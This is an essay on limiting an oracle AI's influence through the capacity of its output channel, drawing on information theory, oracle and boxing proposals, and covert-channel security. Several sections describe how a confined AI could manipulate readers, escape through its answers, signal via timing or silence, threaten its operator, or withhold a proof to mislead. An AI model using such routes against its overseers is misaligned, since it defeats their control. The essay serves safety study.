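# Measuring an AI system's influence by the capacity of its output channel

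## What it means to measure an AI's influence by its output

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It has no robot arm, bank account or internet connection, so it can change the world only through the people who read its answers. Researchers have proposed the design as a cautious way to use a machine that may be more capable than its makers. This raises the questions of how much an oracle can change and whether anyone can set an upper bound on that in advance. One approach counts the different messages the AI could send. Another compares what happens with what would have happened had the AI sent nothing.

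The smallest useful oracle is an AI that answers only yes or no. Suppose a regional authority asks it whether a dam will hold through the spring flood. If it answers "no", the authority moves 40,000 people out of the valley. If it answers "yes", they stay. The AI's influence is very small when measured by the number of answers it can choose between, but large when measured by the number of people its answer affects.

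### Bits, entropy and capacity

The count of messages is the easier side to make exact, because Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, already measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender could have chosen. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Since k bits distinguish 2^k options, a teletype with 32 symbols sends five bits per symbol. The dam oracle sends at most one bit per answer.

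When some messages are likelier than others, a sender conveys less on average than the count of messages suggests. Entropy corrects for this. For messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and it reaches its maximum when all the messages are equally likely. If the dam oracle answers "yes" in 99 cases out of 100, its entropy is only 0.08 bits per answer. But entropy is an average, and here the average is a poor guide to danger: the rare "no" carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of surprise, and it is the "no" that empties the valley. Anyone who wants a ceiling should work from the messages the AI could send and not from its habits so far.

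Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable tells you about another. Let X be the answer the AI chooses and Y the answer that reaches the authority. Then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Now suppose a bad line flips one answer in ten, the same error rate that MacKay (2003) gives to a faulty disk drive in his textbook on information theory. If the AI chooses "yes" and "no" equally often, the received answers also split evenly, and H(Y) is 1 bit. Given X, the received answer is still uncertain in the proportion 90 to 10, which comes to 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or 0.47 bits. The line therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per use.

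The line carries less than 0.9 bits per answer, even though nine answers in ten arrive intact, because the authority does not know which ones the line has flipped. In Shannon's extreme case, a line that flips half the answers still gets half of them right, but it carries no information, so the receiver would do as well by tossing a coin.

If the AI had chosen "yes" nine times in ten, the mutual information over the same line would have been only 0.21 bits. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, C = max I(X;Y). For this line it is 0.53 bits, reached with the even split. Capacity is attractive as a safety limit because it depends only on the line and so holds whatever strategy the AI follows.

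Noise protects less than it seems to, though. MacKay calculates that simple repetition would take about sixty of the faulty drives to make one drive with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, but Shannon proved that sufficiently long codes can do it with two. So over many answers, close to 0.53 bits per answer can get through with almost no errors.

The calculation also doesn't measure honesty. If X is the true state of the dam, the same formula describes an oracle whose verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which scores 0.53 bits. An oracle that is wrong 90% of the time scores the same, and one that always lies scores a full bit, because a reader who knew the error rate could reverse every answer.

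Without noise, a channel's capacity is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to language models by placing a fixed filter between the model and the outside, which turns whatever the model writes into one of a limited set of permitted messages. An engineer can then calculate the capacity by counting those messages and taking the logarithm. By the data-processing inequality, the filtered message carries no more information about whatever produced the text than the text itself does, provided the filter works from the text alone. The low-bandwidth oracle, an AI that may only pick from a short list of answers, relies on the same calculation.

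### Three senses of influence

Shannon put meaning aside on his first page as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Warren Weaver, a mathematician who wrote the introductory essay in Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, illustrated this with a sender who chooses between two messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". The choice conveys one bit. Information in this sense depends on what the sender could say, regardless of the length or force of the message sent.

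Weaver also distinguished between the accuracy of the symbols, their meaning, and their effect on the receiver's conduct. He argued that any limit on the symbols also limits their meaning and effect, since the receiver can interpret and respond only to the symbols that arrive. He was right, and the hope of restraining an AI with a narrow channel rests on this argument. But the argument doesn't establish which aspect of conduct the limit applies to.

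An AI's "influence" can mean at least three things. It can mean the difference the AI makes, measured by how far the world ends up from where it would otherwise have been. It can mean steering, which is how finely the AI can select among outcomes. It can also mean value, which is the amount of good or harm that results.

Steering has a formal definition, called empowerment. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines it by fixing a starting state and a number of steps, then finding the probability of each outcome for every possible sequence of actions. These probabilities define a channel from action sequences to outcomes, and the channel's capacity is the agent's empowerment. The result depends on which features of the outcome one records. If one records only whether the town is empty, the dam oracle's empowerment is one bit when the authority always obeys. It falls to 0.53 bits, the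 capacity of the noisy line, when the authority does the opposite of what the answer implies one time in ten.

A message can have a very large effect while giving its sender little control over the outcome. Suppose a missile crew receives either "launch" or "hold". That is one bit, so the sender can choose whether there is a war, but not who survives or what they build afterwards. That choice can make about as large a difference, and destroy about as much value, as any message could. Almost all of that power comes from the missiles and from a crew that has drilled for years to act on one word.

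A weather report that gives one of 16 descriptions for each hour of the day in each of 100 towns takes 9,600 bits, at 4 bits per entry. A forecaster free to print anything could arrange who carries an umbrella in each town at each hour. This is far finer control than the launch order allows, but on most days it hardly matters. The size of an output's effect is also distinct from its value. A forecast of sunshine may send half a million people to the beach instead of a museum and leave nobody much better off. A storm warning to one fishing boat changes only that boat's course, but it saves the crew.

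Channel capacity limits only how finely an AI can steer events. If the AI affects the world only through its message, the data-processing inequality applies again, so later events cannot carry more information about the AI's choice than the message does. With one bit, the AI can choose between two futures, or between two probability distributions over futures, but the inequality does not limit how different the two options are.

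### Baselines, and why records mislead

Measuring difference or value means comparing the AI's effect with a baseline course of events. The baseline is usually counterfactual, meaning it describes what would have happened if some fact had been different.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured influence. Suppose the authority's own inspectors would have ordered an evacuation with probability 80%, and the authority always follows the oracle's answer when it gets one. A "no" then raises the probability of evacuation by 20 percentage points compared with never switching the oracle on, and by 100 points compared with a "yes". Silence is also an awkward baseline, because an authority that expects an answer by noon may take silence as a warning. Silence is then a third message, and the channel carries up to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

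*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) compares the world with the AI switched on to a baseline in which it is switched off. One variant leaves the content of the AI's message out of the comparison. This blocks other routes of influence and leaves all the risk in the output, which the paper concedes "can still be very dangerous".

We can't observe the same event both with and without an AI's advice, so the counterfactual has to come from a model or an experiment. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment that records what a chess player would do without advice. The player commits to a move, sees the advice of a much stronger program, and then either keeps the original move or switches to one the program suggested. If the final move differs from the original, the advice caused the change.

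Records of past answers alone can't show how much influence the oracle has. For example, the river might run high in half of all springs, and the authority might evacuate exactly when its own gauge reads high. If the oracle answers "no" in exactly those springs, but nobody sees its answers, the records will show a perfect correlation between answers and evacuations, with one bit of mutual information, even though the oracle has no influence.

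To measure the influence, one must set the answer by hand, regardless of the river, and see what happens. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(evacuation | answer = no) is the probability of an evacuation given an observed "no", which here is 100%. P(evacuation | do(answer = no)) is the probability given a forced "no", which stays at 50%. Records can also understate influence. An oracle that has answered "yes" every spring shows no mutual information with anything, even if its first "no" would cause the town to evacuate. Empowerment avoids both mistakes because its table lists what follows each action, including actions the agent has never taken.

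### Where the oracle came from

The idea of confining a powerful machine and using only its output goes back at least to Eric Drexler in 1986. The name "oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Bostrom gave an early sketch in a 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*. He imagined telling a machine to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and to deliver it as a ten-page print-out. He thought this goal would be easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world according to human wishes.

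Ten pages of text is a high-capacity channel. At 3,000 characters a page, using only 26 letters and a space, it can carry about 140,000 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant, so if the text has to read as English, the capacity is closer to 70,000 bits.

Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who had already raised the central objection, that asking an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality "by using you as intermediary". Bostrom did not dispute that anyone able to question the oracle would be very powerful. He answered that the right to ask would need limits, and that a wise asker could use the first answers to make later steps safer.

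More systematic treatments followed. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined the AI confinement problem as, roughly, the problem of keeping an AI in an environment where it can't send out information without authorisation. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had proposed a "leakproof" route to machines that surpass human intelligence, and he claimed only that the protocol he proposed might delay the harm. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design, including the psychological weaknesses of the people who talk to it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the idea of an oracle to a much wider readership.

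Later work has strengthened Wilson's objection. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. In the chess set-up of Miller and colleagues, a player receives advice without knowing whether the adviser is friendly or wants the player to lose. A typical position offers thirty-odd legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits. A hostile adviser has to recommend moves that look good to a human but fail several turns later, because the player would stop listening after obvious blunders. To find such moves, it needs a model of how people see the board. A friendly adviser may also struggle to be believed, since the best move may look bizarre and a hostile adviser can imitate any reassurance. A player who is close to losing might follow the advice even while suspecting an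 enemy, having little left to lose. The effect of the same five bits therefore depends on the player's skill, suspicion and desperation, and can range from nothing to deciding the game.

The capacity of an oracle's answer channel limits its influence only if the AI has no other way to affect the world. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that writers often assume oracles to be "boxed", or sealed off from the world except for their answers. An AI restricted to one-bit answers could have more influence than that bit allows if it can also signal by how long it takes to reply, or if an engineer reads its working notes and acts on them. Whether a real box can be sealed that tightly is a question for computer security. The oracle proposals assume such a box and address what an AI can do through its answers.

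## An AI that may only pick from a short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle is the simplest narrow-channel design. People write a list of permitted answers in advance, and the AI can only pick one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) developed the design under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of the things it could print would eventually lead people to release it.

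Armstrong and O'Rourke model an oracle that makes a single decision. When asked a question, it chooses an output from o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and e. The output e, for "escape", leads to the AI's release and earns the maximum reward, while every other output earns less. An AI that maximises reward therefore chooses e, whatever the question was. The low-bandwidth oracle also maximises reward, but it must choose from a shorter list, L = {l₁, …, lₘ}, that does not contain e. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either answer would lead to the AI's release.

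The designers also make the reward episodic, so the AI is rewarded for one answer and nothing that happens after the episode counts. This is necessary because, if the reward covered many questions, the AI could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Several oracles answering parts of one question could do the same.

### Which questions suit the design

One of the paper's examples is a list of companies, with a reward for naming the one whose shares do best over the next week:

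R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the length of the list and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. Naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0. On a list of 1,024 companies, where an answer takes ten bits, naming the third best earns 0.998.

People read the oracle's answer before the week is over, so the answer can affect the result. Suppose company A would gain 5% and company B 4% if the oracle printed nothing, and suppose investors add two percentage points to whichever company it names. If the oracle names A, then A finishes first with 7%. If it names B, then B finishes first with 6%, against 5% for A. Both answers earn the full reward, so the oracle can choose which company finishes first.

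Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude such cases with a condition they call "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where o′ ranges over L. The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had left its answer blank. The right side is the answer that scores best when people read it and react. In the share example the left side is A alone and the right side is a tie between A and B, so the question fails. A question about tomorrow's rainfall passes, because clouds do not respond to forecasts. When the condition holds, the oracle's answer matches that of a counterfactual oracle, a design that earns its reward only when nobody sees the answer.

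The condition protects the accuracy of an answer but does not limit its effects. For example, a storm forecast does not change the storm, but it may keep a whole fishing fleet in harbour. Checking the condition also requires knowing what would have happened if the oracle had given a blank answer, which nobody can observe when it gave a real one.

For some questions, there is no obvious way to score the answer even afterwards. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, describes a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder asks the oracle to name a team, picks a second team at random for comparison, pays both for a year, and rewards the oracle if the funder judges that the oracle's team did better.

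Choosing from the list now takes 20 bits, though, and the episode lasts a year, so the oracle gains from anything within that year that makes its team look good. A commenter on the contest pointed out a worse possibility. Suppose a hostile AI is about to appear, and one of the listed actions would stop it. The oracle could recommend a different action, one that lets the hostile AI take over and give the oracle its full reward. The harm would come from the oracle's choice, even though every item on the list might look sensible to the people who wrote it.

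### The counting bound

It is possible to calculate how much harm such a choice can add. Let s stand for the circumstances in which the answer arrives, such as the weather or the state of the markets, and let p(s) be their probability. The AI may know s when the authors of the list did not. Let h(m,s) be the probability of some harm if message m arrives in circumstances s, and let q(m|s) be the probability that the AI then chooses m. If the AI affects the world only through its message,

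P(harm when the AI chooses) = Σₛ p(s) Σₘ q(m|s) h(m,s)

No q is larger than 1, so deleting the q's can only raise the total:

P(harm when the AI chooses) ≤ Σₛ p(s) Σₘ h(m,s) = Σₘ h(m)

where h(m) is the harm that message m would cause on average over the circumstances. A k-bit list has 2^k messages. If someone drew one of them at random, the probability of harm would be the average of the h(m), written h̄. The sum is 2^k times the average, which gives the counting bound:

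P(harm when the AI chooses) ≤ 2^k × h̄

Nothing in the derivation depends on how intelligent the AI is or what it is trying to do.

When an AI knows more than its readers, the risk it poses can exceed the risk of its single worst message. Suppose that "stay" kills people in the 1% of springs when the dam breaks, and that "leave" kills people in a different 1%, when the mountain road is icy. Each message has a 1% risk, and so does a coin toss between them. But an AI that can foresee both dangers can say "stay" when the dam will break and "leave" when the road will be icy, causing deaths in 2% of springs, the sum of the two risks.

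If a random message from a ten-bit list has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, then even a hostile AI of unlimited intelligence has at most a 1,024 × 10⁻⁹ chance of causing one, or about one in a million. Each further bit doubles this bound if the random-message risk stays the same. At 20 bits, the size of the funder's list, the bound is about one in a thousand. At 30 bits, or roughly six letters of text, it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the risk.

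The bound can be useless even for a one-bit answer. Suppose the oracle's output controls a missile launcher, so that "launch" always starts a war and "hold" never does. A random answer starts a war with probability 1/2, so the bound on the probability that the oracle's answer starts one is 2 × 1/2 = 1. This provides no protection, because no probability can exceed 1 anyway.

Adding harmless items to the list doesn't lower the bound, because it lowers the average risk and raises the multiplier by the same factor. If one message among 2^k is certain to cause harm, a random message causes harm with probability at least 1/2^k, and multiplying by 2^k gives a bound of at least 1. The bound is low only if each item's risk is small enough that the risks of all the items add up to little.

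The bound also applies to good outcomes. If one of 1,024 compounds cures a disease, a random pick has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, while a well-informed oracle can find it every time. This improvement is the reason to consult the oracle. The design works best when the items on the list differ greatly in how much good they do but hardly at all in how much harm. The same arithmetic applies to quantilizers, AI designs that pick at random from the better actions a trusted human might take.

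### Who writes the list

The safety of this method depends on who compiles L and how they know that its items are safe. For questions that need free-form answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permitting only messages shorter than K, but they don't say how to estimate it. Length is also a weak guide to danger, since a single word such as "launch" can be dangerous. A short message can also lead the reader to a longer text stored elsewhere, for example by giving a page number or the code of a shortened web address.

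The model also covers only one danger, the AI's release. It treats an answer as safe as long as the AI stays in its box, even if the answer bankrupts the person who asked or starts a war. Anyone writing a real list would have to decide which harms they care about and estimate h(m) for each harm.

Testing can't practically establish a risk as low as one in a billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the random-message risk is below that level would take about three billion trials without a catastrophe. Past records are easier to get but can be badly misleading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs are toxic, and a regulator's reviewers catch all 50 before approving anything. The regulator's records will show no harm from approved drugs. But if an oracle may name any of the 1,000 for approval without review, a random choice is toxic 5% of the time, and a hostile AI that knows which drugs are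 toxic can name one every time. The records cover only answers that careful people chose, so they don't measure the harm that would follow if somebody forced an answer, which is what the counting bound depends on.

Changing what people do with the items is often an easier way to make them safer. If a laboratory tests whichever compound the oracle names before any patient takes it, h(m) falls for all 1,024 compounds, and the oracle can still find the cure. The launcher has no such step between the answer and the outcome.

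The bound also depends on counting the messages correctly, and the written list rarely includes all of them. Silence is a message too, and Armstrong and O'Rourke rightly include this blank answer in L. It hardly matters on a list of 1,024, though it gave the dam oracle a third message. Delay can add far more. If the reader can see in which minute of an hour the answer arrived, each of the 1,024 answers comes in 60 versions. With silence, that makes 61,441 distinguishable messages, or 15.9 bits. If a random combination of answer and minute still carries a risk of one in a billion, the bound rises from one in a million to about one in 16,000. A yes/no oracle with the same visible timing has 121 messages, or 6.9 bits.

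Engineers can stop the AI from conveying extra information through its timing or silence by releasing the answer at a fixed time and printing a default item from the list if the AI has chosen nothing. They also need to block error messages, garbled output and confidence scores, which can carry information too. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a software layer emits only permitted actions whatever the AI chooses. The proof does not cover false or manipulative content, timing, side channels, hardware faults, or effects that bypass the layer.

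### A prover that reports only whether a theorem is provable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a design in which an AI can report only whether it has proved a mathematical statement, and cannot falsely report that it has. People choose the statement in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The AI searches for a proof and sends what it finds to a checker, a simple program that tests every step. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads the proof, because it might contain a message from the AI, and thermite then destroys the checker.

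The AI controls less than one bit here, because a correct checker outputs 0 whenever the statement has no proof, whatever the AI does. If a proof exists and the AI has found it, the AI can choose the output by submitting or withholding the proof. A 1 can therefore be trusted even from a hostile AI, to the extent that the axioms and the checker are sound.

A 0 means only that no valid proof arrived. The online essay *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains why no real machine could always tell whether a proof exists. Suppose a device could do this for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and someone asked it whether the axioms prove that a certain program eventually stops. If the device answered yes, the program would stop. If it answered no, the program would run for ever, because if the program stopped, a record of its steps would be a proof.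 The device could therefore tell whether any program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

The main objection to the design is that it has little use. Researchers seldom know exactly which statement they need proved, and much of their work is finding it. If they let the AI suggest statements, its output channel becomes much wider, because each suggestion is a message that somebody reads.

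### What one verdict changed in October 2026

People would still like to settle some statements that were formulated decades ago, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Programmers know many shortcuts, but according to ETH there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps.

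In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), with a version for the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic soon released its own. Refuting ETH also refutes a stronger hypothesis, SETH. Lance Fortnow described the results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch.

Suppose the world had learned that ETH is false because someone asked a provability oracle whether the axioms prove this, and the checker printed 1. Many theorems in the field have the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". For example, if ETH is true, solving the clique problem on a network of n points takes exponential time, where a clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. That single digit would leave all these theorems correct, but they would no longer give anyone a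 reason to think the problems are hard.

Fortnow's reaction came close to this. He wrote that he had not verified the proof, but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

The verdict had so much effect because of what its readers believed and had built on that belief. A yes/no verdict on a statement nobody had built on would also take one bit, but it would change almost nothing. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow conceded that nobody could be completely confident of strong assumptions such as SETH, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. The grounds for such beliefs could be thin, as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) shows. In it, Gasarch published a draft from about two years earlier that gave two reasons to believe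 a pair of related conjectures. The first was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he noted was not mathematical evidence, and the second was that he personally thought the conjectures were true.

The one-bit answer in this example would not have revealed the new algorithm, which solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. The answer mattered at once to theorists but hardly at all to engineers who solve such puzzles, since even the algorithm has little practical use so far. With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, the exponent for a million switches is still about 0.97n, compared with n for trying every setting.

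Theorists wanted the argument as well as the answer. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (Xu, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable". He and his colleagues prepared a clearer rewrite before the release. Two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after the announcements. All of this required people to read a long text written by an AI, a channel that the provability oracle closes.

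A hostile prover could not have faked the refutation, but it could have withheld it. Readers who understood the design would then still have treated ETH as an open question, but the AI would have misled anyone who took the 0 as evidence for ETH, making them more confident in a false statement without presenting a false proof.

### The operator in the sealed room

Other designers leave the AI free to write at length and try to remove its reason to influence the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an AI that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the AI receives zero reward for the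 remaining time. The AI maximises reward only for the current episode, so all the rewards it maximises are fixed before the operator can carry out any plan in the outside world.

The AI must also come to believe this. It might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number sits in the computer's memory, and that an operator it had tricked could change the number later. Cohen and his colleagues therefore penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. They prove that, if the penalty is severe enough, the AI will very probably end up with a model in which outside events cannot affect its current reward. The proof assumes that accurate models in which outside events can affect that reward need more memory. The evidence for this assumption is slight, as they acknowledge. It comes from ten simulated control tasks, in which programs for larger environments tended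 to need larger neural networks. The proof also applies only to the long run, and Cohen and his colleagues have only informal arguments for the period before that.

The design's limit in bits applies to the operator rather than the AI. If he could send signals through the walls, the AI could affect the outside world before the episode's rewards were settled. The authors argue that a suitable room would keep him from passing on more than "X bits" during an episode, with X left for the builders to choose. The limit ends when the door opens, and he leaves with everything he remembers. The counting bound would apply to what he takes with him only if he also had to choose from a short list when he left.

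The AI still has a reason to influence the operator while he is in the room, because he gives the rewards. It gains from a convincing answer whether or not the answer is correct, and it could threaten to cause damage outside unless he rewards it well. Cohen and his colleagues reply that it could only cause such damage through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This works if he recognises the threat, but if he believes in a flawed plan, he will take it out of the room with him.

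The room is a glass box inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum around each inner layer. The operator types by blocking laser beams, and explosives destroy the whole installation, with him inside, if the pressure in the vacuum rises. The paper also considers neutrinos, which a detector outside might use to track his movements, but dismisses them because a human body stops only about one every few years. It treats vibrations in the solid support that holds up the glass box as a bigger concern, and proposes damping them and then adding enough random noise to hide any remaining signal.

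## How computer security measured small leaks

Security engineers were measuring leaks through narrow channels long before anyone designed a sealed room for an AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program that someone else wrote and owns, such as a firm that gives its payroll to a stranger's tax program. Wrong results would be evidence that the program had miscalculated, but the firm would probably never find out if the program passed the payroll to its owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and the AI confinement problem that Yampolskiy defined in 2011 is a version of it.

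The tax program has to send its owner at least a copy of the bill. Lampson thought that even if the bill's format were restricted, the amounts could convey "a few bits or tens of bits" of the customer's data. To eliminate this leak, he suggested that the customer calculate the bill from published prices. An oracle's answer is like the bill because someone outside has to receive it. But Lampson's remedy would make an oracle useless, because a person who dictates the answer learns nothing from it.

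Lampson distinguished legitimate channels, such as the bill, from covert channels, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer, which nobody intended for communication. He doubted that any rigorous method could find all the covert channels in a moderately complex system. Blocking every channel could take a lot of resources, so he mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage: limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

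### Limits in bits per second

The US Department of Defense set numerical thresholds for small leaks in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which engineers called the Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, covers computers that hold secrets but also serve users without clearance to see them. It classes a covert channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeds 100 bits per second, and considers less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

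The figure of 100 came from the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The guideline's rationale was that a computer can hardly be called "secure" if it can leak secrets as fast as an ordinary device prints. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, adds that these terminals were teletypes and that the thresholds were only ever guidelines. He also notes that some hardware channels carry thousands of bits per second and are nearly unavoidable.

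A channel of 1 bit per second can carry 86,400 bits in a day, or about six pages of text at the density of Bostrom's ten-page print-out. Whether that matters depends on the secret. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* compares two cases. In the first, a computer processes 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A leak of 10,000 bits per second would release about 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and the guide treats this as negligible. In the second, the secret is a 64-bit encryption key used for eight hours. A leak of 0.1 bits per second would reveal the whole key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate it treats as negligible in the first case.

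The guide concludes that setting the right limit requires studying the particular use. Under a later US security control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, each organisation should look for possible channels and estimate their maximum rates.

Lowering a channel's capacity can also make legitimate use harder. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a database in which all 15 users must approve every change, so one user's vote can convey a hidden bit to the user who requested the change. The system can obscure that signal by making users refuse at random. If each refuses 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest user then needs 4.9 attempts on average to make a change. At 30%, the capacity is about 0.005 bits, and the honest user needs about 210 attempts. Adding noise to an oracle's answers would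 involve the same trade-off, because the noise would spoil useful answers as well as harmful ones.

### Why a channel with zero capacity can still leak

Moskowitz and Kang's main objection was to the use of capacity as the only measure. Capacity per unit of time is a long-run rate. If N(t) is the number of different messages that a noiseless channel can deliver in time t, its capacity is the value that

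log₂ N(t) / t

approaches as t grows without limit. A rate of this kind is useful to someone who worries about long files, but it can be very misleading about a single short message.

They give the example of a channel that carries one bit per use and takes twice as long each time. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, and the third takes 4, so n bits take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The capacity is the limit of n / (2ⁿ − 1) as n grows, which is zero. Yet the channel delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. If a tick lasts one second, a 30-bit message takes 34 years, but the first bit arrives after a second, and one bit is enough to tell the dam authority whether to evacuate. Another of their channels carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that, and its capacity is also zero.

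To cover such cases, Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" for use alongside capacity. It combines the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it gets through. The people responsible for a system decide which combinations they will tolerate. They might accept the leak of a ten-bit message if it takes a week, but not if it takes a second. They can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang left the specific values to later work.

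*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) makes a related distinction. A "fixed-source" system, such as one protecting the encryption key, is compromised once a small, fixed amount of information leaks. A "continuous-source" system, such as one protecting the satellite images, is compromised only if information leaks at a sufficiently high rate. An oracle whose single verdict can cause the evacuation of a valley resembles a fixed-source system, so a cap in bits per second would do little to limit its influence.

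### Two programs that leak about the same number of bits

Counting the total number of bits instead of the rate removes the problem of the slowing channel, but we still have to choose how to count them, and Shannon's averages can go badly wrong here. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) showed this with two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number, where all 2⁶⁴ values are equally likely. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last nine bits of the secret.

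The mutual information between secret and output is 9 bits for program B. Program A reveals all 64 bits in one case out of eight, which contributes 64/8 = 8 bits to the average. In the other seven cases, its output shows only that the secret is not divisible by 8, which contributes 7/8 × log₂(8/7), or 0.17 bits. The total for program A is 8.17 bits, so it seems slightly safer than program B.

An adversary who sees the output and gets one guess at the secret will be right at least one time in eight with program A. With program B, 55 bits remain unknown, so the chance is 1 in 2⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. The average for program A understates the danger because it combines a few complete disclosures with many outputs that reveal almost nothing.

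Smith therefore started from the adversary's chance of success. The vulnerability V of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value, which is the chance that the best single guess is right. The min-entropy is log₂(1/V). If P(x) is the probability of secret x before anyone sees the output, and P(y|x) is the probability of output y when the secret is x, then

V before = maxₓ P(x)

V after = Σ_y maxₓ P(x) P(y|x)

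min-entropy leakage = log₂ (V after / V before)

One bit of min-entropy leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess. By this measure, program B still leaks 9 bits, but program A leaks 61 bits, because it raises the chance from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 1 in 2³.

The measure also gives sensible results for information that people publish on purpose. In one of Smith's examples, voters choose between two candidates as if by tossing coins, and officials announce only the totals. With six voters, the announcement raises the chance of guessing how everyone voted from 1/64 to 7/64, so it leaks log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

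Smith acknowledged that a single number can't describe every threat. A program that always prints everything except the last three bits of the secret also leaks 61 bits. An adversary with eight guesses is certain to succeed against that program, but the extra guesses hardly help against program A. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A might be more dangerous, because the adversary knows when the program has printed the secret and can guess only then.

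### What a k-bit answer can be worth to its reader

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, allowed for such differences by letting the analyst specify what the adversary gains. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value of taking action w when the truth is x. It can reward a near miss, a partly correct guess or a correct guess within several tries. The theory therefore applies to much more than stolen secrets, since the "adversary" can be anyone who receives a message and then makes a decision, including a person who consults an oracle.

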